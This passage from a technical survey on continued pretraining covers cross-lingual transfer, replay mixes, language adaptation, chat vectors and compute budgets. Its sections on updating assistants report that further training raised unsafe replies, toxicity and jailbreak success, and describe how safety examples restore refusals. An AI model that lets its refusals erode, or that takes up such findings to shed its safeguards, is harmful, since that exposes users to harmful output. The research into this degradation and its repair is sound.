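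English was among the five best helpers for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, followed by French (16) and Spanish (13). A shared script mattered more than a shared language family. The average score was negative even between languages with the same script (−0.23, compared with −0.39 for different scripts), so a typical pair interfered more than it helped. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A.

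In *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.2 billion weights on up to 16 languages and budgets of 5 to 100 billion tokens. For each language, they calculated how many tokens a single-language model would have needed to reach the same loss. Transfer from other languages shrank as the budget grew, and it mattered most for languages with a small share of the mix. This agrees with the shrinking savings in the Chinese experiment.

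#### The cost of serving more languages

A model that reads many languages has to fit them all into the same weights. Longpre's group fitted the loss on each language as

$$L = L_{\infty} + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages and $D_t$ the tokens for each. More languages make the capacity term worse and the data term slightly better. To serve $r$ times as many languages at the same loss, a developer needs about $r^{0.97}$ times the computing. Four times as many languages call for 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the tokens, which is 3.8 times the computing but 32 percent fewer tokens per language.

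These figures assume a new model. A developer who continues training an existing checkpoint normally cannot enlarge it. With $N$ fixed, quadrupling the number of languages makes the capacity term about 16 percent larger, though more data can offset some of that increase.

#### When starting again becomes cheaper

Longpre's group also asked when a single-language model trained from scratch overtakes one continued from a multilingual checkpoint. For models of 2 billion weights it happened after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The fitted rule in the paper's text puts the crossover at about 206 billion tokens for that size and about 510 billion for 8 billion weights. (A figure in the same paper prints a constant nine times larger, which does not match the measurements.)

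This is weak evidence of how soon training from scratch would catch up with a well-trained released model. The paper reports that the starting checkpoint was trained on 1 billion tokens, which, if correct, made it a very weak starting point. In Zheng's experiment, the continued models were still ahead when the runs ended. The comparison also covers only the target language, so it leaves out the abilities in other languages that the new model would lack.

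### Do facts cross between languages?

A lower loss in Chinese could come from shared grammar, from names and numbers, or from knowledge of the world. Developers usually hope for the last of these, and Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found little of it. They trained models from scratch on two languages in equal parts and scattered 2,048 invented facts through the text, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted accuracy on questions in language A by

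$$\text{accuracy}_A = c + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count how often the fact appeared in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the worth of reading a fact in the other language. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9 percent for English and Arabic at 360 million weights, so roughly a hundred readings in Arabic helped English answers as much as one reading in English. For English and Russian it was 1.9 percent, and in a model of 7 billion weights it reached only 5.9 percent.

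Their next experiment suggests that separate tokens are one cause of the poor transfer. They trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each used its own set of token numbers. Facts learned in one copy did not transfer to the other at all. Transfer rose to 83 percent when the two copies of each token shared half of their embedding, but only to 9 percent when they shared a fifth. Giving each pair the same starting embedding and then letting them train freely gave 79 percent. Translating Arabic word by word into English tokens before training raised transfer between real Arabic and English from 0.9 to only 12.6 percent, so separate tokens are only part of the barrier between natural languages.

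This complicates vocabulary extension. Adding tokens for Thai or Hindi lets the model read and write the language using fewer tokens, but it also gives the language more tokens that no other language shares. The new tokens' starting embeddings come from fragments of their own script, not from English words with the same meaning. Gaber's group did not study continued training, where the model has already learned the English facts and may have read each of them thousands of times, so the size of the problem in that setting is uncertain.

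### What to mix with the new language

Held-out loss in the new language is a poor guide to how much English a mix needs. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) report that leaving English out did not change this loss, which matches the Chinese result. But models trained without English soon lost some of their ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, and this later hurt their performance on tasks in the new language. Kotha and Liang likewise found that replaying English improved results on Basque questions. Elhady's group found that changing the mix in stages, or keeping a running average of the weights, reduced the need for English.

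Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, compared 36 updates. They took three starting models and three groups of four or five languages, and used either ordinary text in each language or pairs of translated sentences, with or without program code. Each mix had about 100 million tokens of text, which the models read twice, and the mixes with code added 50 million more. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the languages grouped by how much text exists in them:

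| Training text | Topic classification, high-resource languages | Topic classification, low-resource languages | Translation score (BLEU), high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.6 | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary text | 64.2 | 52.0 | 25.5 |
| Translated sentence pairs | 71.4 | 62.9 | 7.5 |

Training on sentence pairs helped the model sort headlines by topic in the smaller languages, but made its translations almost unusable. After finishing a Chinese translation, for example, it would continue in Marathi, because it had learned from the format that text in one language is followed by text in another. BLEU compares the output with a reference translation, so the extra text lowers the score even when the translation itself is good. The drop in BLEU therefore probably overstates the loss of translation skill.

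Adding code to the ordinary text raised topic accuracy at every resource level, from 64.2 to 68.5 for Llama on the high-resource languages. This may have worked as replay, since the model had already trained on a lot of code. With ordinary text alone, the model got worse at the high-resource languages, even though these included Chinese and German, which were both in the training mix. An update of only 100 million tokens, spread over several languages and without deliberate replay, could teach the model little but disrupt much of what it had learned.

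Whole articles can be paired across languages, as sentences can. In *Enhancing LLM Language Adaption through Cross-lingual In-Context Pre-training*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) joined the English Wikipedia article on a subject to the article on the same subject in another language, so that the model read the English before predicting the other text. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on seven kinds of task in six languages. The original model averaged 41.7, a model trained on the same articles without pairing them 43.3, and the model trained on the pairs 45.5. Training on the articles therefore added 1.6 points, and pairing them added another 2.2. The English half of each pair also serves as replay, and the method doesn't need translations, so it works for any language with a reasonable Wikipedia.

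### When there is little text

Many languages have less than a billion tokens of web text. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2024), in *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language*, simulated this scarcity by limiting German to 250 million tokens. About 20 of the languages in mC4, a large multilingual web collection, have less than that. They trained models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, 5 percent German and 95 percent English, so each German document appeared about 20 times in training.

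A model trained on only 250 million German tokens plus ordinary English web text did as well on translated question tests as one trained on 5 billion German tokens and no English. With better-filtered English text, it matched a model trained on 10 billion German tokens. The filtering helped only for European languages, not for Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For Japanese, adding Chinese text helped more than adding English text.

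Seto's group found that going from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters improved models trained on 250 million German tokens only slightly. With 1 billion German tokens, the improvement was about twice as large. About 40 languages in mC4 have less than a billion tokens, so for them a bigger model is a weak substitute for more text. These models were trained from scratch, though, and a released model starts with much more training.

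#### Repeating text and translating it

Repetition stretches a small corpus, with diminishing returns. In the formula from Longpre's group, $U$ unique tokens read $D$ times in total (so $D/U$ passes) count as

$$S(D;U) = U\left[1+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right] \quad \text{for } D > U$$

If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, five passes over 100 million tokens would be equivalent to 273 million fresh tokens, and more passes could never raise that above 300 million. Seto's group also saw scores level off after about ten repetitions.

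Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted the *AfriqueLLM* models to 20 African languages. They capped the largest languages at about 1.07 billion tokens each and repeated the text of the smallest, so Tswana's 92 million unique tokens became 368 million. The 4-billion-weight Gemma model still gained 16.1 points in Oromo, averaged over several tests, with only 93 million unique tokens. It gained 1.7 points in Swahili, which had almost 3 billion, because it was already fairly good at Swahili.

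Machine translation is another source of text. Seto's group translated English web pages into German, and models trained on the translations did as well as those trained on real German text, or about 1 percent better. The tests were also translated from English, which may have favoured these models. Yu's group had GPT-4.1 translate 324 million tokens of English documents and worked mathematics problems, and reports that this improved the models, but its own comparison is less clear. In the 4-billion-weight Gemma, adding the translations to a mix that already had code and mathematics changed the African mathematics score from 14.7 to 14.8 and the knowledge score from 36.1 to 35.9. The group did not train the 12-billion-weight version on that mix without the translations, so the translations' effect there cannot be isolated.

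Code and mathematics seem to have mattered more. Training on ordinary text alone lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's score on African-language mathematics from 24.1 to 23.8, while adding code, mathematics and translations to the training data raised it to 30.9.

#### Related languages

Experiments give little support for the idea that training a model on one language, such as Zulu, improves it in a related one, such as Xhosa. Li, Ji and colleagues tested each of their 36 models on languages related to the ones it had trained on, and accuracy fell in 25 of them, including all twelve Llama 3.1 models. Yu's group trained models on 20 African languages and tested them on others left out of the training text, such as Ewe and Wolof. The 4-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 scored 32.3 on these before this training and 32.0 after it. When the group added 30 more languages to the training text, the score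 rose to 48.6. The average over the original 20 stayed at 58.3, so the added languages caused no visible loss in the original ones at this scale.

This is consistent with the benefits that Longpre's group measured between Spanish and Catalan and between Indonesian and Malay, because the model in that experiment also trained on a lot of text in the target language. Text in a related language can supplement target-language text but does not seem able to replace it.

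Spreading a token budget over many languages can make a model worse at the ones it already handles. Wu's group tested EMMA-500, a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained further on 136 billion tokens in more than 500 languages. The average score rose from 23.3 to 33.3 in Thai, which Llama 2 could barely handle, but fell from 40.9 to 28.1 in Portuguese.

### What recent projects spent and gained

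The table covers projects from 2025 and 2026. Each project used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a project. Yu's group averaged scores on seven African-language tests, Wu's group averaged scores on seven kinds of task, and Smith's group used Global-MMLU. The replay share is the share of text in languages the model already handled well. Changes are in percentage points or the equivalent.

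| Project and starting model | Tokens in the update | Replay share | Gain in the new languages | Change in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 20 African languages: Llama 3.1 8B | 25 billion | 17% | +14.1 | −7.5 |
| Same text: Gemma 3 4B | 25 billion | 17% | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| Same text: Gemma 3 12B | 25 billion | 17% | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Same text: Qwen 3 8B | 25 billion | 17% | +25.6 | +0.6 |
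| Same text: Qwen 3 14B | 25 billion | 17% | +23.3 | −3.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, Japanese: Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 billion | 51%, paired articles | +4.3 | Not among the test languages |
| Wu and colleagues, Thai: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 billion | 70%, paired articles | +4.7 | Not among the test languages |
| Smith and colleagues, Hindi, Vietnamese and others: LFM2-8B-A1B | 400 billion, after 600 billion for the new embeddings | Balanced mix of all its languages | Vietnamese +11.6, Hindi +7.6 | +1.7 on MMLU |

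The five African models are the most informative rows because they trained on the same text. In that text, 17 percent of tokens were English, French, Portuguese or Arabic (English alone was 4 percent), and another 8 percent were code and mathematics. The change in English still ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 7.5, so the replay share alone does not determine how much English a model loses. The models that learned the most also did not forget the most, as Qwen 3 8B had the largest gain and lost no English.

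Yu's group concludes that a starting model's general ability matters more than its previous knowledge of the languages. Qwen 3 started with the lowest scores on African languages and so had the most room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain its gains. After the update, the 14-billion-weight version scored 63.6, ahead of an unmodified Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights at 60.7. A comparison within the Qwen family supports a milder version of the claim, that previous knowledge helps, but by much less than the starting gap suggests. Qwen 3.5 4B started far ahead of Qwen 3 4B on African languages (46.0 against 31.5), but after the same kind of update the two scored 57.1 and 54.9.

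The differences in gains across tasks also fit what Gaber's group found about facts. Qwen 3 8B improved by 41 points in translation and 28 in mathematics but by only 10 on general knowledge. The model could already do arithmetic and needed to understand the question in Hausa or Zulu. Knowing a fact in English seems to have helped less, although the comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty.

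Token budgets differ widely for models of similar size. Wu's group raised Thai scores by almost 5 points with 0.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Liquid AI used. Liquid used most of its tokens to make a new vocabulary usable, and the benefit of that vocabulary is speed as much as accuracy. AI Singapore's update for Southeast Asian languages used about as many tokens as the African one, but its model was so much larger that this came to only about 0.3 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.8 to 6 for the African models.

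Thai benefited most from Liquid's new vocabulary, which encodes the same Thai text in a quarter of the tokens, but Thai also has the least test coverage. Global-MMLU has no Thai version, and Smith's group did not test Thai separately.

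## Updating models that already follow instructions

Most studies so far measured base models, but most people use assistants, which have also gone through post-training. A developer can update an assistant on newer text by continuing to pre-train its base model and then repeating the post-training. This requires the base model and the post-training data, and many outside teams lack one or both. The alternative is to continue pre-training the assistant itself, which is cheaper but can damage its ability to follow instructions, its refusals of harmful requests and the format of its answers.

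The abilities a model gained in post-training, like its other old abilities, have no protection when the loss covers only new text. The format of web pages is also a problem, because an assistant learns from conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from its own, and web pages have no such markers. Training on raw pages therefore teaches the assistant to continue documents, as the base model did before post-training.

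### Updating the base model first

Öncel and colleagues gave original and updated versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same post-training, using Tulu 3, an open collection of post-training data. This consisted of instruction training, then preference training, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The table gives average accuracy on the dated news questions, old and new together. All updates in the table used 6 billion tokens.

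| Model | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, original | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2-7B, updated | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, updated at $10^{-5}$ | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, updated at $10^{-6}$ | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The gains from the update persisted after instruction training. The updated OLMo2 led by 0.05 both before and after it, and the better Llama update's lead went from 0.02 to 0.03. Preference training then widened OLMo2's lead slightly and cut Llama's to 0.01. The researchers describe this as a difference between the two model families but acknowledge that two models are too few to establish one. The changes are also about as large as the variation between repeated updates, so the difference could easily be noise.

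Llama's gain was also uneven. After instruction training, the updated model correctly answered 47 percent of multiple-choice questions about recent events, against 38 percent for the original. On true/false questions about recent events, its accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.55 but its macro-F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47, so it favoured one of the two answers more than before.

Instruction training lowered every model's accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09, more than any update had raised it. Some of this drop may come from the test, because the assistants had to write out their answers. The researchers recommend updating before instruction training but did not try the opposite order. They also did not test whether the finished assistants followed instructions or refused harmful requests as well as before.

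Updating an assistant on general web pages can make it worse at reasoning, even when its developers repeat the instruction training. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) compares models that all trained on the same worked reasoning examples. Without an update, the average score over five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming was 46.3. After an update on FineWeb-Edu, the average was 44.3, and the score on every test was lower. When scientific papers rewritten as multi-step writing sessions replaced 30 billion tokens of the web text, the average was between 45.7 and 46.8.

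The evidence is more favourable where the update adds a language. *Krutrim LLM* (2025) compares versions of a model for Indian languages with and without continual pre-training, both given the same small set of instruction examples. Human raters scored the version with continual pre-training substantially higher.

The way new text portrays AI may also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added 500 million tokens of synthetic text that portrayed AI systems as either well or badly behaved. The base models misbehaved less after training on the positive portrayals and more after the negative ones, and the effect was largest when the text came in the last 1 percent of training. Such text is far less concentrated in an ordinary crawl, but an update always comes after the original training.

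### Post-training without safety examples

Repeating post-training restores refusals only if the new post-training teaches them. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCOMM*, tested two public models whose makers had continued pre-training Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2B on telecommunications text. The makers then used a general instruction set with no explicit safety examples. Another language model judged whether each reply to a harmful prompt was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on DirectHarm and HexPhi, two collections of harmful prompts:

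| Model and test | Original assistant | Telecom assistant | Telecom assistant after safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DirectHarm | 12.2 | 78.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, HexPhi | 6.9 | 73.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-2B, DirectHarm | 6.8 | 77.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2B, HexPhi | 3.0 | 88.5 | 11.4 |

The repair in the last column was one more pass over the instruction set with 2,500 safety examples mixed in. It lowered scores on the telecom tests by at most 1.3 points, but unsafe replies remained slightly above their original level.

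Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the telecom text itself brought back harmful behaviour. Their comparison cannot show this, because it has no model given the same instruction training without the telecom text. A base model has had little training in refusing, so it might well comply with harmful requests after any instruction training that leaves refusals out. Whatever the cause, a team that replaces a company's post-training with an open instruction set has to add safety examples and test the refusals again.

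### Continuing to train the assistant itself

Li and Lee ran an early test of the cheaper option. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences, in the prompt and reply together, that duplicate another one. These are the results for Chinese prompts:

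| Model | Replies in Chinese | Repeated sequences | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 79% | 80% | 24.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Chat, after the update | 84% | 55% | 5.7% |
| Chat, LoRA update at $3\times10^{-5}$ | 29% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Chat, LoRA update at $3\times10^{-4}$ | 91% | 62% | 8.0% |

The update taught the assistant to reply in Chinese, but it also made its output more repetitive and toxic, partway back to the base model's levels. The remedies that reduced this damage mostly worked by limiting how much Chinese the model learned. LoRA at the low rate caused little repetition, but the model still answered most Chinese prompts in English. Freezing particular layers or modules gave similar trade-offs.

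A developer who tested only in English would have missed most of the damage. The MMLU score rose from 46.6 to 49.1, and with English prompts toxicity stayed near zero and repetition rose only from 8 to 14 percent. The score on an English test of truthfulness did fall, from 44.6 to 40.2. The original assistant's toxicity rate of 0.2 percent on Chinese prompts is little evidence of how it would behave in Chinese, because it answered those prompts in English.

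Later work confirms that training on raw text can break an assistant, but does not always do so. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) reports that the standard method left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 with very poor conversational abilities. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained two small assistants on either a few thousand news articles or 50 scientific papers, then asked questions about them. On the news questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 34.7 to 0.2 after full training but rose to 37.2 with LoRA. Qwen3-1.7B was practically unaffected, and neither model collapsed on the scientific papers.

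To address this, the researchers turned the new text into conversations. A program hides a phrase in a sentence, the user asks the assistant to fill it in, and the loss is computed only on the reply. With this format, Llama scored 35.6 on the news questions after full training. Across all settings, this kind of exercise beat plain text in 19 of 24 comparisons. Each result comes from one run on a small corpus, and the researchers tested only question answering, so the results do not show whether the models kept their refusal behavior.

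*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures how refusals change when several finished assistants are trained on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Models that had trained on text about their intended values from the start of pre-training still scored better on tests of those values, but their refusals were no better protected.

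In that experiment, replaying 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, just under 5 percent of all samples, brought the success rate back to about 2 percent. The run was closer in size to fine-tuning than to a web update, so an update with billions of new tokens might need a different share. A team without the original safety examples would have to write its own. Text that the model generates from an empty prompt may not be a good substitute, because it resembles ordinary documents and *Forgetting in Language Models* did not test whether replaying it preserves refusals.

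Short fine-tuning runs on questions and answers also weaken refusals. When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 600,000 telecom questions, unsafe replies on DirectHarm rose from 11.3 to 27.0 percent. Fine-tuning on only 80 questions raised them to 17.5 percent. Such fine-tuning keeps the conversation format, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of training on raw text.

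### Adding post-training back with a chat vector

A developer can also try to restore an assistant's behaviour by arithmetic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtract the weights of a base model from those of the assistant built on it, and add the difference to the updated base model:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{assistant}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{updated}} + \alpha\,\tau$$

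Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and is 1 in the simplest version. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the assistant and 0.46 after the update, the new model gets 0.49. Combining the weights takes no training or instruction data.

Huang's group continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and compared several ways of making an assistant from it. GPT-4 graded the replies to 80 questions out of ten, and GPT-3.5 judged the replies to seven kinds of sensitive prompt. The last column averages the unsafe rates over the seven:

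| Procedure | Grade | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Update the base model, then instruction training | 6.13 | 21.4% |
| Update the base model, then add the vector | 7.03 | 6.1% |
| Update the base model, then instruction training, then add the vector | 7.37 | 3.4% |
| Update the assistant itself, then instruction training | 6.46 | 7.9% |

In this experiment, the vector worked better than either updating the assistant directly or giving the updated base model only instruction training, and combining the vector with instruction training worked best. The comparison doesn't include full post-training in Chinese with preference data, so it doesn't show that the vector can replace such training.

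The vector can also carry over too much of the original assistant's behavior. When Huang's group added it to another Chinese model, only 20.9 percent of the replies to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9 percent, but also raised the share of unsafe replies to prompts about insults from 2.5 to 47.5 percent. When the model had instruction training in Chinese before the half-strength vector was added, every reply was in Chinese and at most 1.5 percent were unsafe in any category. The Estonian project *EstLLM* (2026) likewise added a scaled vector after its own instruction and preference training.

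#### When the vector fails

Adding the vector assumes that the update and the post-training change the model's behaviour independently. Let $f$ be any score the model computes, such as the score of a word that begins a refusal, and let $\Delta$ be the change in weights from the update. To second order,

$$f(\theta_0+\Delta+\tau) - f(\theta_0) \approx \big[f(\theta_0+\Delta)-f(\theta_0)\big] + \big[f(\theta_0+\tau)-f(\theta_0)\big] + \Delta^{\top}H\,\tau$$

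where $\theta_0$ is the base model and $H$ is the curvature of $f$. The first two terms are the separate effects of the update and the post-training. The last is their interaction, which grows in proportion to the size of the update, so a vector that works after a small update may fail after a large one.

Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, found a pattern that fits this. They continued pre-training the Ministral 3 base models on Swedish news mixed with 30 percent other text, using either full training or LoRA, and then added the vector at full strength. These are average scores on six editorial tasks, such as writing headlines and classifying articles:

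| Model | Before the update | Full training | Full training + vector | LoRA | LoRA + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 39.7 | 41.5 | 39.1 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| 8 billion weights | 41.6 | 44.1 | 38.6 | 44.5 | 46.0 |

The vector improved both LoRA models and harmed both fully trained ones. In the larger fully trained model, the score for classifying articles by topic fell from 72.4 to 42.3. The average change in the weights, relative to their original size, was 0.08 for LoRA and 0.18 for full training. Other factors being equal, the interaction would be a little over twice as large after full training.

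Borggren and colleagues call the cause unclear, and suspect that the result may also depend on the model family, since earlier successes came mostly from Llama and Qwen. Their tasks do not test refusals. As a precaution, one can measure how far the weights moved and try several values of $\alpha$, which takes little compute because each trial needs only an evaluation.

Results can differ within one model family. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes adding vectors to two Qwen3 models after an update on Cantonese text. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.2 percent above the assistant that supplied its vector. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.6 percent below its corresponding assistant, with the loss concentrated in the English MMLU. Unlike the smaller model, it is a mixture of experts and its vector came from an assistant built for extended reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate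 the effect of size.

A larger vocabulary causes a more basic problem, because the extra tokens have no counterpart in the original assistant. For Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral, Huang's group left out the input and output embeddings and added the rest of the vector at half strength. The resulting assistant scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the one Breeze's developers released.

The method also needs the original base model, which some developers withhold; Zhang and colleagues give Phi-4 as an example. Averaging the weights of an updated assistant with those of the original assistant avoids this requirement. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes doing this with three assistants of 7 to 24 billion weights after an update on medical text. *Soro* (2026), a Tajik project based on Gemma 3, averaged the models after its own instruction training and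 found that a mix of about 20 percent original assistant and 80 percent updated model worked best. Unlike adding a vector, this average undoes a fifth of the change the update made to each weight.

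## Setting a token budget

After choosing a base model or an assistant as the checkpoint, a developer must decide how many tokens to train it on. The calculation is short, but its inputs are harder to determine because the best replay share and the useful amount of new text depend on the checkpoint. The developer can only guess these values before running trials.

### Choosing the goal and estimating the shift

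The developer should first write down how much the old abilities matter (the weight $\lambda$ from the first section) and how far the loss on old text may rise. The two mixture formulas gave different replay shares largely because their designers set different limits on that rise. If a team sets no limit in advance, it can justify almost any replay share afterwards.

A replay share also implies a weight. Thede and colleagues show that if an update runs until it converges, a share $r$ counts old text

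$$\kappa = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

times as much as new text, so at 25 percent replay old text counts a third as much. They also work out the weight if every token the model had ever read counted equally. Their 12-billion-weight Nemotron model read about 20 trillion tokens in pre-training and about 5 billion in the update, so old text would count 4,000 times as much as new, which corresponds to a replay share of 99.98 percent. Nobody would pay for that, so every practical update gives up some retention on purpose. A short run gives up less than $\kappa$ suggests, because the model starts out good at the old text and the run ends before it has settled.

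A developer can estimate the shift between the old and new text without training. They can compare the starting model's loss on samples of each, count tokens per character, and count the words in the old test text that are missing from the new text. For a web crawl, they can also check what share of the addresses earlier crawls had already visited. The loss comparison can mislead if the new text contains a lot of noise, such as serial numbers.

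These are reasonable settings for the first trials, based on the experiments in earlier sections. The ranges are rough, and results on the actual checkpoint should override them.

| Update | New tokens | Replay share | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update on newer web pages | 2 to 6 billion, filtered | 0 to 10% | $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Monthly web updates for years | 1 to 3 billion each | About 50% | $1\times10^{-4}$, lower in later updates |
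| Language or field with plenty of text | 10 to 100 billion | 20 to 30% | $3\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-4}$ |
| Language with little text | All of it, for a few passes | 30 to 50% | $3\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-4}$ |

### The arithmetic

Two formulas cover most of the budget:

$$D_{\text{total}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{1-r}, \qquad C \approx 6\,P\,D_{\text{total}}$$

Here $D$ is a number of tokens, $r$ is the replay share, $P$ is the number of weights and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per weight to make each prediction, and about four more operations per weight to compute the gradients.

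Take a model with 8 billion weights, 100 billion new tokens and 25 percent replay. The total is 100 / 0.75, or 133 billion tokens, and the compute is

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.33\times10^{11}) \approx 6.4\times10^{21}$$

If the original run used 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3.1 8B, it took about $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations, and the update takes 0.9 percent as many. Raising the replay share to 50 percent would lengthen the update to 200 billion tokens and raise that figure to 1.3 percent.

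Dividing the number of operations by the speed of the hardware gives the training time. The European Commission (2025), which uses the same approximation in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 processor at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that speed, the update needs about 3,600 processor-hours.

An update on newer web pages is far smaller. Suppose the same model trains on 6 billion filtered tokens and the developer adds no replay, because most of the pages are revisits anyway:

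| | Language or field | Newer web pages |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens | 100 billion | 6 billion |
| Replay share | 25% | 0% |
| Total tokens | 133 billion | 6 billion |
| Operations | $6.4\times10^{21}$ | $2.9\times10^{20}$ |
| Share of the original run | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| H100 processor-hours | 3,600 | 160 |
| Time on eight processors | 19 days | 20 hours |

A developer could try nine learning rates for the web update, as Öncel's group did for its Gemma model, using less than half the compute of the language update. The web update is therefore limited by the availability of good text and good tests much more than by compute.

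The formulas leave out the computation for trials, evaluation and any repeat of post-training. Replay on Demand roughly triples the computation. For a mixture-of-experts model, $P$ should be the number of weights that each token uses. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion weights but uses 17 billion per token, so using the larger number would overstate the computation 23-fold.

### How much new text is enough

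In web updates of OLMo2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked, scores on both the news questions and the general benchmarks levelled off within the first third of the run. Training Gemma-3-1B for seven passes over the same 6 billion tokens instead of one took seven times the compute, but raised its average macro-F1 only from 0.51 to 0.52, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

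This is good evidence that scores on a broad test of recent news stop improving, but weaker evidence that the model has stopped learning. Part of the gain on those questions came from a better balance between "true" and "false" answers, which a model could learn quickly. The curve probably flattens later for rare facts. If a fact appears on only three pages of a crawl, the model may not reach any of them in the first 2 billion tokens.

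The supply of filtered pages also limits the token budget. The 6 billion highly rated tokens came from about 16 months of crawls, or roughly 0.4 billion per month, so collecting the 2 billion tokens at which scores levelled off would take about five months. Monthly updates from such text would be tiny, and one or two updates a year seem more sensible unless the developer accepts lower-rated pages.

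A model keeps learning for longer when the new text differs more from the old. Thede's group trained on about 5 billion tokens of German or legal text without replay, and the loss on held-out text from the same source converged only after about two passes. They then added half a pass with a falling learning rate. Two to three passes are therefore reasonable for a corpus of that size. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens in the new language would do better to use the same compute on text the model has not read than on repeated passes.

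### What developers have spent

Published token budgets for code and general-purpose models vary more than a thousandfold. The largest come from companies that continued training their own models. DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-Coder-V2 by training an existing model on 6 trillion more tokens, of which 4.2 trillion were code and mathematics and 1.8 trillion (30 percent) were general text for replay.

Two reports describe runs of about a trillion tokens. *Seed-Coder* (2025) trained a code model with 8.2 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens and calls the last trillion "continued pretraining", although it was the final stage of one project. That stage used better and longer documents and a lower learning rate, first about $9.5\times10^{-5}$ for 400 billion tokens and then $3\times10^{-5}$ for 600 billion. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) trained a Seed-Coder checkpoint on 1.3 trillion further tokens, using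 one saved before the final cut in the learning rate so that the model could still adapt easily. Unusually, this run taught the model to fill in blocks of hidden tokens instead of predicting the next token, which may explain the large budget.

Narrower goals usually come with smaller token budgets. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes how Mify-Coder's developers extended a model for business text to programming. *QuantCode Model* (2026) describes further training of two Qwen models on 5 to 6 billion tokens of code for automated trading. The run had 2,250 steps of 512 sequences with 8,192 tokens each, for a total of 9.4 billion tokens, or 1.5 to 2 passes over the corpus.

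| Model | Year | Starting point | Tokens in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | Kimi K2, near the end of its run | About 15 trillion, text and images |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 2024 | An earlier general model from DeepSeek | 6 trillion |
| Stable-DiffCoder | 2026 | Seed-Coder, before the final decay | 1.3 trillion |
| Seed-Coder, last stage | 2025 | The same model after 5 trillion tokens | 1 trillion |
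| Mify-Coder | 2025 | A model for business text | Up to 200 billion |
| QuantCode | 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B | 9.4 billion |
| Composer 2 | 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Not published |

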